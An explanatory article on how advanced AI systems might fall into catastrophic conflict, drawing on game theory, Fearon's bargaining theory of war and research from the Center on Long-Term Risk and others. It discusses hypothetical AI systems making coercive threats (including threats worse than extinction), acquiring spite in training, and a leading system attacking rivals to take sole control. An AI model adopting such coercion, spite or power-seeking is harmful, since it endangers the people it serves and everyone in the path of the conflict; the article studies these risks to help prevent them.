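# Catastrophic conflict between advanced AI systems and how it might be prevented

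## Conflict between AI systems and the game theory behind it

Advanced AI systems may one day bargain with each other over high-stakes matters such as territory, computing power, or the terms on which rival states coexist. Much of that bargaining would presumably end in a deal, but if it failed and the parties were able to do enormous damage, the result could be catastrophic conflict. The theory behind this concern comes from economics and the study of war, and is mostly older than AI.

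Suppose two AI systems, A and B, act for different developers and claim the same 100 units of some resource. A could use all 100, B could use at most 50, and a war would leave both with nothing. A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of 33 units to B, keeping the rest for itself. B has bound itself in advance to refuse anything under 50, so it refuses, and they fight. Both would have been better off if B had accepted 33 units or A had offered 50. The numbers are illustrative, but the set-up comes from *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research organisation whose staff have written much of the work on this subject.

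B gains nothing at the moment it refuses an offer knowing that war will follow, but its policy of refusing bad offers may have benefited it earlier, because a party with a reputation for rejecting them is harder to exploit. The Center on Long-Term Risk article lists several ways an AI system could acquire such a policy: training alongside other agents might have rewarded it, the system might have learned it by imitating humans, or its overseers might have built it in to strengthen their bargaining position. Real opponents often fight a little and then resume negotiating, but this helps less if the first exchange is devastating or if B cannot undo its commitment. Real parties are also unsure of each other's strength and resolve, which makes bargaining more likely to fail.

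### The basic terms

The case assumes a multipolar scenario, in which several AI systems, or groups of humans and AI systems, hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. This sort of conflict would be less likely if a single actor came to dominate. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) accepts this as a first impression but doubts that the matter is so simple, because international relations scholars have long argued over which distributions of power are safest.

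Costly conflict is an outcome that every party likes less than some other outcome they could have reached. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies this test after the fact, so a choice that was sensible when a party made it can still end in costly conflict. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) The test also depends on what the parties want. A system that valued its rival's ruin for its own sake might not regret a war, however much it harmed everyone else. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* therefore separates conflict that is costly by human standards from conflict that is costly by the AI systems' own, though a war that destroys resources will usually be both.

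A bargaining failure occurs when parties end up in costly conflict even though a settlement that was better for all of them existed. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no party worse off and at least one better off. Going from war to either a 67–33 or a 50–50 division is a Pareto improvement, but going from 67–33 to 50–50 is not, because A loses. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that allow no further Pareto improvement. A and B both want an outcome on the frontier but disagree about which one.

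A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies. Carrying out a threat normally harms the threatener too, so the target has reason to suspect a bluff. Threats therefore depend heavily on credible commitment, which means binding one's own future behaviour in a way that others have good reason to believe. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built an automated system, nicknamed Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate how commitment can serve both good and bad ends. The system deterred attack because it was hard to call off, which would also have made a false trigger very hard to stop. In the paper's benign example, an AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information that someone had shown it, which no human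 can reliably do.

A conditional commitment is one whose content depends on what the other parties have committed to. A simple example is "I will disarm if you have bound yourself to disarm", which removes the fear of being the only side to concede.

### The game of Chicken

Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can drive straight on (Dare) or turn aside (Swerve). Game theorists write this as a payoff table, in which one player chooses the row, the other chooses the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first. Players prefer outcomes with higher payoffs. The payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

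| | B Dares | B Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A Dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A Swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to Swerve, A does better to Dare, getting 5 instead of 3. If A expects B to Dare, A does better to Swerve, getting 1 instead of −9. The same holds for B. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice: A Dares and B Swerves, or the reverse. These outcomes are stable because neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. A prefers the first and B the second. The even-handed outcome, where both Swerve and get 3, is not stable because either player could get 5 by switching to Dare.

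There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Suppose B Dares with probability p. Then A's expected payoffs are:

- from Dare, −9p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 14p
- from Swerve, 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

A is willing to randomise only if the two expected payoffs are equal. Setting 5 − 14p = 3 − 2p gives 12p = 2, so p = 1/6, and by symmetry A must also Dare with probability 1/6. The players then crash with probability 1/36, a little under 3%, and each has an expected payoff of 8/3, less than the 3 it would get if both always swerved.

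Outside this equilibrium too, a player who thinks the chance that the other will Dare is below 1/6 does best to Dare. If both players believe this of each other, they are certain to crash, even though both have reasoned correctly from their mistaken predictions. Clifton gives this as an example of how rational agents can end up in destructive conflict. Making the crash worse raises the confidence a player needs in order to Dare but does not remove the problem. If the crash payoff is −99 instead of −9, the threshold drops to 1/51, but two players who are both sure enough of the other's caution still crash, and they lose eleven times as much.

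In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of this family, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer that both cooperate. Nearly everyone agrees on what would happen without a deal, so both sides can see that a binding agreement to cooperate would benefit them. Chicken has no such agreed baseline. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider a proposal to toss a coin over who gets to Dare while the other Swerves, which is worth 3 to each player on average. A player who expected to get 5 without the deal will turn it down, and a player who expected less has a reason to claim that they expected 5. Safe Pareto improvements, one of the main remedies researchers have proposed, are an attempt to get around the lack of an agreed baseline.

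The power to make binding agreements also does not solve this problem by itself. According to results known as folk theorems, players with suitable commitment abilities can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. In this game a player can always secure 1 by swerving, so every agreement from (5, 1) through (3, 3) to (1, 5) qualifies, and the players still face the original problem of choosing one.

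### Two rules for dividing the gains

Economists have proposed general rules for making that choice, called bargaining solutions. The mathematician John Nash proposed the first well-known one in 1950. His rule is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, where each party's gain is how much more it gets with the agreement than without one. Nash proved that only this rule meets a short list of conditions, including that removing an option that wasn't chosen must not change the result.

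Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected that last condition in 1975. They thought that possible agreements should count even if nobody ends up choosing them, and they required instead that a party never receive less when its opportunities improve. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

The two rules divide the resource differently between A and B. Suppose A receives x units and B receives 100 − x, but B can use no more than 50. Nash's rule maximises x(100 − x), which is greatest at x = 50, so the parties split the resource evenly. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule starts from the most that each could gain, 100 for A and 50 for B, and sets x/100 equal to (100 − x)/50. That gives A about 67 units and B about 33, which is two thirds of each party's maximum. In the opening case, A followed the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule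 and B followed Nash's, so together they claimed about 117 of the 100 units.

Both positions are defensible. A can argue that an even split gives B everything it can use but gives A only half of what it can use. B can reply that being able to use more doesn't entitle A to a larger share. The two systems would have reached a deal if both had used the same rule, whichever it was. The Center on Long-Term Risk article raises the concern that separately developed systems might come to use different rules. This could happen without anyone having written a rule down, since a trained system's standard for an acceptable offer may exist only implicitly in its behaviour.

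Some evidence from humans suggests that standards of this kind vary with upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The article cites Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2005), who found that average offers were usually between 42% and 48% among Western university students but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. It is a plausible guess that differences in training would affect AI systems as differences in culture seem to affect people.

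### Where the concern came from

The economist Thomas Schelling supplied much of the vocabulary. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he argued that a bargainer can gain by visibly limiting its own options, as a driver in Chicken would by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Political scientists later developed a bargaining theory of war to explain why states fight even though war harms both sides and both would be better off settling on the likely result. In an influential 1995 paper, James Fearon pointed to private information, promises that nobody can enforce, and stakes that the parties cannot divide.

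Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced many people concerned about AI to the idea of a multipolar outcome. Clifton then combined these ideas in the 2020 research agenda, written at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Clifton argued for treating AI separately because the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously with the parties' power, and because machines may differ from people and states in how well they can make binding commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another. Besides autonomous machines, the agenda covers humans who use narrow but powerful AI tools, since they could fail in the same ways.

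The idea has since spread more widely. The textbook chapter *Conflict*, from AI Safety Book, applies the bargaining theory of war to AI agents. The report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation has 44 authors from universities, AI companies and research institutes, including Clifton and Oesterheld. It carries a disclaimer that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

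Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents want and by whether people would want them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. In one of their experiments, two language models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle, one having learned American rules of the road and the other Indian ones. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the specialised training.
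- Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals partly diverge. The authors use the word broadly, for any outcome short of the Pareto frontier, so that it covers an exhausted fishery as well as a war.
- Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations.

Researchers define "miscoordination" and "conflict" differently. Clifton counts a crash in Chicken as miscoordination, because each player guessed wrongly about the other, whereas Hammond and colleagues count it as conflict, because the players want different things. The second usage has the practical advantage of separating two problems that greater AI capability may affect differently. Agents with a common goal have every reason to use better communication and reasoning to avoid accidents, and Hammond and colleagues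 expect miscoordination in their sense to recede as AI systems improve. They do not expect the same of conflict, where greater capability may also make each side better at pressing its own claim.

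## When a conflict between AI systems would be an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills everyone or permanently destroys most of what humanity could have achieved. Most failed bargains come nowhere near that. Two AI purchasing agents that deadlock over a contract are in costly conflict, and so are two states whose AI-run cyberattacks black out each other's cities for a week, but people recover from both. For a conflict to be an existential catastrophe, four conditions must hold together:

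- Several AI systems hold comparable power (a multipolar scenario).
- Their aims, or those of the people they serve, are opposed.
- They can do damage that nobody can later undo.
- Humanity, or the future it hopes for, lies in the path of that damage.

Avoiding one of these conditions may not make the world safe. If a single system with bad aims took control of everything, humans might have no future even though there would be no war.

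### One dominant power or several

The argument that one system will dominate starts with AI that does AI research. The developer with the best system could use it to build a better one, and so pull further ahead of rivals with weaker systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers a possible American lead, describes how a small initial advantage might compound in this way. It also reports a stronger claim, that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could prevail in every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a developer in that position could forcibly stop every other AI programme.

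The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of how many such systems to expect the polarity problem, and they offer a simple model of it. The first powerful system wants to remove any rival that could interfere with its plans, and the second wants to be able to resist. Three lengths of time decide the outcome:

- the attack time, which the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival
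- the defence time, which the rival needs to protect itself
- the lag, by which the rival trails the leader.

The leading system wins outright if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to build a defence. If the rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to build a defence, it is safe from day 18, so a 10-day attack succeeds and a 30-day attack comes too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate about a 0.3% chance that a single system ends up in control when the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with modest uncertainty about each. When the averages are 60, 6 and 3 days, that outcome is close to certain. The time systems take to become dangerous does not affect the result if it is the same for both.

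They argue provisionally that the real values favour a single winner. In cyberwarfare an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed, so attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, though heavy investment may reverse this. When they let the leader choose whether to attack, it usually does, unless failure would badly hurt it through retaliation or lost trade. A leader has more reason to defend if it is unsure that it is ahead, or if it has many rivals, since it would have to beat all of them and any of them might strike first.

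The model is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter, because nobody knows their values. It also assumes that a completed defence will hold, but a leader that kept improving might break through later.

### What current leads show

Present-day data bear more directly on the lag than on the other two quantities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for 352 days from March 2023. From then until June 2026, seventeen other models held the lead, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks. Some of these changes fall within the margin of error, so the top models were often close to tied.

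Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found that they trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six months on a stricter test. The lag in cyber skills, which matter more in a conflict, was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier models. But CAISI, an American government body that evaluates AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber skills than the strongest closed American models.

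A multipolar scenario looks likely if advanced AI arrives the way present AI has. But commercial leads are an imperfect guide to power, because they are based on released products and developers sometimes keep their best models to themselves. Frequent changes in the lead also make it easy to miss the longer gap between countries. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and by as many as 14. In a contest between states, the American developers might all count as one side.

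Whether a seven-week lead is short depends on how long an attack takes. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, it gives the leader ample time for an attack that takes days but makes little difference to one that takes a year.

Leads might also begin to compound in a later period when AI systems do most of the research. If AI were already speeding up its own development enough for one developer to pull far ahead, progress at the frontier should be accelerating, but it has been steady since September 2024, at 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. This is some evidence that no developer is pulling far ahead in this way today, but only weak evidence about the later period.

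Finally, a state that leads in AI may still be unable to dictate to its rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task) would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it increased military capability very rapidly and undermined rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rivals could match a more gradual gain. No one can easily dictate to a state whose AI is a year behind but whose missiles would survive a first strike. Rivals could therefore remain comparably powerful despite a considerable gap in AI, and several leading powers seem more likely than a single dominant one as long as progress stays gradual.

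### Opposed aims, with and without alignment

The parties' interests need only conflict on some issue, and both sides can still want to avoid war. States and companies are already in this position, and AI systems acting for them would take on their disputes.

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want. Intent alignment would not prevent a war between systems whose overseers are rivals. The Center on Long-Term Risk article on coordination compares this case to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the American and Soviet governments came to the brink of total nuclear war. Both would have regarded such a war as a moral catastrophe, and each would probably have preferred complete surrender. The article argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev might have done no better, because intelligence alone does not remove the bargaining problems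 involved.

A war between misaligned systems would be different, because neither side would be defending human interests. The danger it added would depend on what people would have kept without it. War would destroy little that people were going to have if both systems would have pushed humanity aside in peacetime, but it could take away any room that an uneasy peace between them would have left for humans. By this reasoning, people would lose the most in a war between systems that faithfully serve rival human groups, since almost any settlement, and perhaps even a victory for either side, would have left many people with a good future.

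### Damage that nobody can undo

There is the least evidence about whether AI systems could do irreversible damage. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* raises the objection that AI might worsen ruinous competition without bringing it close to existential scale, and that there is no known case of an outcome that bad. History supports this objection, because humanity as a whole has recovered from every war so far, including two world wars.

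The record of past wars is less reassuring than it sounds, because before 1945 nobody had weapons that could threaten civilisation as a whole, and since then there has been no war in which both sides used them. Existing nuclear arsenals are the most concrete means of doing lasting damage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race to build superintelligence would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions. But a nuclear war that destroyed most cities might leave survivors who could rebuild. The Center on Long-Term Risk article treats nuclear war as the best case if AI systems mishandled a standoff like the Cold War, and says far worse would be possible if technology had advanced by then. That may be right, but the worse outcomes depend on weapons that do not yet exist.

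### Three routes to existential harm

Humans could die as a side effect of a conflict between AI systems, even if neither system were hostile to people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that humanity might become a "civilian casualty" of long and fruitless warfare between superintelligent systems. Humans depend on harvests, clean water and a narrow range of temperatures, and machines that need none of these could deprive people of all three while fighting each other.

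People could also survive a war and still lose most of their future. The Center on Long-Term Risk article describes this as a loss of the cosmic endowment, the resources of space that a civilisation might eventually use. The parties could use up these resources in fighting, or fail to make exchanges that would have benefited both. How bad this would be depends partly on ethics, because the loss is much smaller to someone who cares mainly about people alive now than to someone who gives great weight to those who might have lived.

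The remaining route is through threats. Unlike in the other routes, the threatener chooses the harm for its effect on the victims' protector. Suppose system A wants concessions from system B, which faithfully serves a group of humans. A is indifferent to these people. It looks for whatever B would give up the most to avoid, while giving up as little as possible itself.

Suppose B assigns a value of 100 to a good future for these people and 0 to their extinction. If A threatens to kill them, B stands to lose 100. If A instead threatens to keep them alive in conditions worse than death, which B values at −100, B stands to lose 200. The second threat therefore gives A more leverage if it is about as easy to carry out. If A has committed to carrying it out and B refuses, the result is worse than extinction. The numbers are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies whenever a threatener has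 a reason to create things that B considers actively bad, since this would be worse for B than losing everything it values.

Alignment makes this route more dangerous in one respect, because A gains nothing by threatening humans unless B cares about them. Hostage-taking works the same way on a small scale. There is no precedent at existential scale, so the argument rests entirely on incentives. This route also leads to catastrophe only if a threat fails.

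### Whether a balance of power is safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless judge, tentatively, that several powers would be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one system takes over, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if there are many, about a tenth of them will share human values and can bargain for humanity. Even without such allies, humans might keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do. A single dominant system also carries risks if it is obedient. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system overthrows the political and military authorities.

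The calculation assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. But developers use similar methods, and a flaw in those methods could affect all their systems at once. In the extreme case, there would be a 10% chance that every system is aligned and a 90% chance that none is. Humanity's odds would then be no better than with one system, and it would also face the risk of war.

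Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that persistent conflict could reverse their conclusion. A simple formula shows when it would. Let a be the chance that a single dominant system is aligned, w the chance of a catastrophic war among several powers, and s the chance that humans keep a good future if those powers stay at peace. Several powers are then safer than one if

(1 − w) × s > a.

If a is 10% and s is 50%, several powers are safer as long as w is below 80%. If a is 90% and s is 95%, they are safer only if w is below about 5%. The case for balance is therefore strongest for people who expect alignment to fail, and it weakens as alignment improves. The formula treats all bad outcomes as equally bad. Any chance of an outcome worse than extinction would count further against having several powers.

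A more general argument for optimism is that powerful agents with clashing aims usually find ways to coexist. Most species ignore or avoid one another, and some exchange benefits. Rival companies, and even criminal gangs, tend to divide up a market because destroying a competitor takes more resources than working around it. Greater capability might make it easier to cooperate with or avoid rivals, as well as to kill them.

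These examples suggest that fights to the finish are rare, but they may not be rare enough when the two sides could end civilisation. Society carries on after one gang destroys another, but it might not survive even one war between such powers. If the chance of catastrophic war were 1% every year, the chance of at least one within a century would be about 63%.

The analogy may also overstate how cooperative AI systems would be, since animals and companies have long experience of dealing with others. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a system trained without regard to other agents is unlikely to cooperate, however capable it becomes. Once developers deploy it, other agents adapt to it, and the world no longer matches its training. This objection applies to one way of building AI, and developers might partly address it by testing systems against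 agents that adapt, as the paper recommends.

Nuclear deterrence is better evidence for coexistence, because the parties could have destroyed each other and did not. As Katzke and Futerman explain, a state that expects to win a war will still avoid it if winning would mean losing a major city. But deterrence works only while each side's weapons can survive a first strike. If a rival's AI project seemed likely to make a state's weapons vulnerable, that state might attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and it would be more tempted to start such a war if it hoped to keep it limited. Katzke and Futerman assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that states would know this. They do so because advocates of racing rely on these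 assumptions. If the advantage turned out to be modest or slow to arrive, states would have much less reason to attack early.

AI might instead stabilize the balance of power. AI Impacts points out that better information about who is ahead can discourage arms races, because these races continue only while the winner is in some doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, however, predicts pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power and fear of being overtaken. Better information would not always help, since a state that could see it was about to lose its deterrent would have the strongest reason to strike first.

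## Why capable agents can fail to reach a deal

Two sides about to fight would both do better to agree to the likely outcome without fighting, and one might expect very intelligent agents to notice this. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what could stop even rational leaders from reaching such an agreement, and researchers who study conflict between AI systems have built on his answer.

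### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100 units. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 15 units whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 units from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. Both sides therefore do better than war under any peaceful split that gives A between 45 and 75 units, since B then gets more than 25.

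Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It runs from A's expected winnings minus A's costs (60 − 15) to A's expected winnings plus B's costs (60 + 15), so its width is the combined cost of war, 30 units. A change in relative strength moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.7, A would demand at least 55 and B would concede up to 85. An explanation of war must therefore show what kept the two sides from settling inside the range, not only that one side was stronger or expected to gain more than it lost.

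The model includes only losses that the parties themselves care about. If AI systems fought a war that killed a great many people but lost little that they themselves valued, the bargaining range would be narrow.

In a 2022 series for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni describe two ways AGI systems could end up in conflict. The first is that conflict is not costly by the systems' own values, meaning no available outcome is better than conflict for all of them. The second is that conflict is costly, but systems capable enough to start it lack the capabilities to avoid it. Clifton distinguishes three main causes of the second kind: private information, an inability to make credible commitments, and miscoordination. He adapts this list from Fearon and argues that, for agents who maximise expected utility, it is complete apart from a few implausible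 cases.

### Spite and other tastes for conflict

A purely spiteful agent acts as though its goal were to minimise what the other side gets, so it would have no reason to settle. Clifton thinks such an agent is unlikely but points out that milder spite also makes war more likely, because harm to the enemy partly makes up for the agent's own losses.

The effect can be large. If A and B each subtract half of the other's units from their own when they judge an outcome, war is worth 45 − 12.5 = 32.5 to A. A peaceful split of 55–45 is worth the same to A (55 − 22.5 = 32.5), so A's minimum demand rises from 45 to 55. By the same reasoning, the most that B will concede falls from 75 to 65. The bargaining range shrinks from 30 units to 10, and it would vanish if each side cared as much about the other's losses as about its own gains.

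A taste for punishment can also prevent a deal. Clifton describes an "unforgiving" agent that would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. Two such agents will fight if they prefer different settlements. A liking for risk also makes war more attractive, since war is a gamble. Fearon compares a risk-loving leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception.

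AI systems might acquire spite in training. If developers select whichever agent does best relative to its opponents, an agent can gain by lowering its own score if that lowers a rival's score by more. Biologists have studied how similar pressures could cause spite to evolve. AI systems might also learn spite from people. Human negotiators often wrongly assume that whatever one side gains the other must lose, and a system that imitated them could mistake this error for a real desire that the other side lose. These arguments show that spite could arise, not that it is likely.

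Greater honesty would not help two spiteful agents reach a deal, because each wants to harm the other. Developers would have to keep such preferences from forming, for example by changing how they train the systems.

### Private information

Now suppose that neither side is spiteful but they disagree about who would win. A believes it would win with probability 0.8, so it demands at least 80 − 15 = 65 units. B believes it would win with probability 0.6, so it demands at least 60 − 15 = 45 units. These demands total 110 units, but only 100 are available, so no split satisfies both.

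Here the two estimates add up to 1.4, so the sides are too optimistic by a combined 0.4. That is worth 40 units of the prize, more than the 30 they would together lose by fighting. A smaller disagreement would have left room for a deal. If A had believed 0.7 and B 0.5, they would have demanded 55 and 35, leaving 10 units to spare.

Under a standard definition of rationality, agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. If two rational agents disagree about their chances, each must know something that the other doesn't. Fearon's main contribution on this point is to explain why they might not share what they know, even though they seem to have every reason to. B wants A to think that B is strong whether or not it is true, so A learns nothing when B claims to be strong. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate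 military action against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they expected the Russians to bluster.

Proof of an advantage might be more convincing than words, but providing it can give the advantage away. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan might have got a peaceful deal by convincing the Russians of this, but explaining how it planned to win would have reduced its chances.

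War can also follow when both sides agree about relative strength but one doesn't know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose both accept that A has a 0.6 chance of winning, but A is unsure whether war would do B 15 units of harm or only 5. In the first case B will concede up to 75 units, and in the second up to 65. A is sure to get 65 if it demands 65. If it demands 75, the result is either 75 or a war worth 45 to A. The higher demand gives A more on average if A is more than two-thirds confident that war would do B 15 units of harm. If A is 80% confident, it rationally demands 75 and accepts a 20% risk of war.

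B could try to show its resolve by doing something that a less determined party would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its army. This is more informative than talk, but if the action creates a real risk of war, that risk is part of what makes it informative. Gartzke (1999) points out in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in fighting depends partly on chance.

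AI systems may be unusually hard to assess as opponents. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues this about a war between AI systems and people, but several of the reasons would also apply to a war among AI systems. Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a probability of victory. The fighting might be largely digital, with no earlier wars of that kind to learn from, and AI systems can behave unpredictably in situations unlike those developers tested them in.

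Goldstein recognises that a hard question does not always produce disagreement, since both sides might be unsure in the same way and estimate similar odds. But Goldstein thinks people and AI systems might still disagree, because they analyse evidence differently and because people may underrate machines. This part of the argument is weaker for two AI systems, especially if they were trained by similar methods on similar data. Each would probably still have secrets, though, such as capabilities that its developer has not released.

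### What disclosure could fix

If the parties can prove what they know, most of them may end up doing so. Suppose B could be weak, average or strong. A strong B will prove its strength to get better terms. A will then infer that a B offering no proof is weak or average, so an average B will offer proof too, to avoid looking weak. That leaves only a weak B offering no proof, so A can infer that it is weak. Economists call this unravelling, and in the simplest cases the parties' ability to prove their private information is enough for all of it to be revealed.

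It breaks down when giving the proof is dangerous, as it would have been for Japan. Advanced AI systems might have a way round this that human governments lack. Clifton suggests that two systems could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report only what the two sides needed to reach a deal. They might confirm, for instance, that A's chance of winning was 0.6 without revealing the secret weapon that made it so high.

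An agent could also disclose its private information only after the other side has committed to a particular agreement and promised not to misuse what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) found that agents who can do this always have an equilibrium in which they waste nothing on conflict. If agents still fight because of private information, either they could not disclose it this way or they failed to settle on that equilibrium.

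Disclosure may well be impossible at first. AI systems could become able to start a destructive war well before they can examine each other's inner workings or design successors that others can examine. Current systems give some reason to worry about this, since their developers have little insight into how the systems will pursue their goals, despite having access to the code and copies to experiment on. Even a system that knew how to build a more transparent successor might hesitate if a rival could pull ahead in the meantime.

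Some obstacles to a deal might never go away. A side that inspects a copy of the other has to be sure that the copy is genuine and complete. A very complex civilisation's willingness to fight might also depend on so many things that others could discover it only by running computationally demanding simulations of what it would do. These limits are speculative, and the obstacles that would arise early seem more important for anyone deciding what to do now, because people would still have some control over how AI systems were built.

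### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight if they cannot rely on each other's promises. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100 units, and each would lose 15 units by going to war. They agree that A would win a war today with probability 0.6, so A can expect 60 − 15 = 45 units from fighting now. But neither can use the prize until later, and by then A's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.2. B could then expect 80 − 15 = 65 units from fighting, so it would concede at most 35. Even if B promises A a larger share today, A cannot rely on that promise, so it attacks.

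B would gladly promise A 50 units to prevent this, because keeping the other 50 is better than the 25 it expects from war. Once B is stronger, however, it can expect 80 − 15 = 65 from fighting, so it has no reason to accept 50. A knows this and doesn't believe the promise. A attacks because it expects the later peace to be much worse than the one it could fight for today. As Fearon emphasises, A need not fear that B will attack it later.

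Large advantages from striking first can also prevent a lasting deal. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting. A would win with probability 0.8 if it attacked first but only 0.4 if B did. A will then attack unless peace gives it at least 65, and B will attack unless peace gives it at least 45. These demands add up to more than 100, so although both would prefer some peaceful divisions to an ordinary war, at least one of them will always be tempted to attack. Fearon doubts that this has often been enough to cause a war. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. First-strike advantages are more plausibly dangerous because they narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

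*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that preventive wars and first-strike wars have a common structure. In both, bargaining fails when power can shift by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after subtracting what each side could get by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 100 − 45 − 25 = 30 units and the shift from 0.6 to 0.2 is worth 40, so bargaining fails.

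The same comparison suggests that AI systems would be less likely to fight for these reasons if war would devastate them. If each side lost 50 units in a war instead of 15, A could expect only 10 units from fighting today and B would later concede as many as 70, so A would wait. The disagreement about who would win would no longer rule out a deal either. Private information and shifting power therefore better explain wars that the AI systems expect to survive with fairly small losses, including wars in which humans suffer most of the damage.

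Powell also questions whether better information would do much to prevent war. Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939, which made it more willing to fight. Many civil wars last for years after both sides understand each other's strength and determination. Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Powell takes these cases as a sign that some other problem, such as a lack of credible promises, prevented a deal.

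AI could shift power faster than states have had to deal with before. Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power relative to humanity because they improve predictably with more data and computing power, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and they may increasingly improve themselves. Sudden gains are the most worrying because they leave less time to negotiate. If power shifts smoothly, rational parties may be able to adjust a bargain step by step. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent a sudden shift in power.

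These reasons apply less directly when both parties are AI systems, because their relative strength then depends on whether one improves faster than the other. If both became ten times as capable, their chances against each other might hardly change. The leader among today's developers changes frequently, which suggests that a rival can often catch up. But an AI system that expected its opponent to make a breakthrough it could not soon match would be in A's position.

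Sometimes the concession itself shifts power. Goldstein gives the example of a dispute over whether AI systems may improve themselves. Any compromise that allowed some improvement would make the AI side stronger in the next round of bargaining. Two AI systems dividing computing power could have the same problem, since whichever got more could use it to become stronger and then demand even more.

### Prizes that cannot be split

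Some prizes seem impossible to share, such as a holy site or a throne. If A must have all or nothing, there may be no split between 45 and 75 to agree on. Fearon accepts that this could in principle explain a war but doubts that it often does, because the parties can usually pay each other compensation, add other issues to the deal or take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to divide construction contracts.

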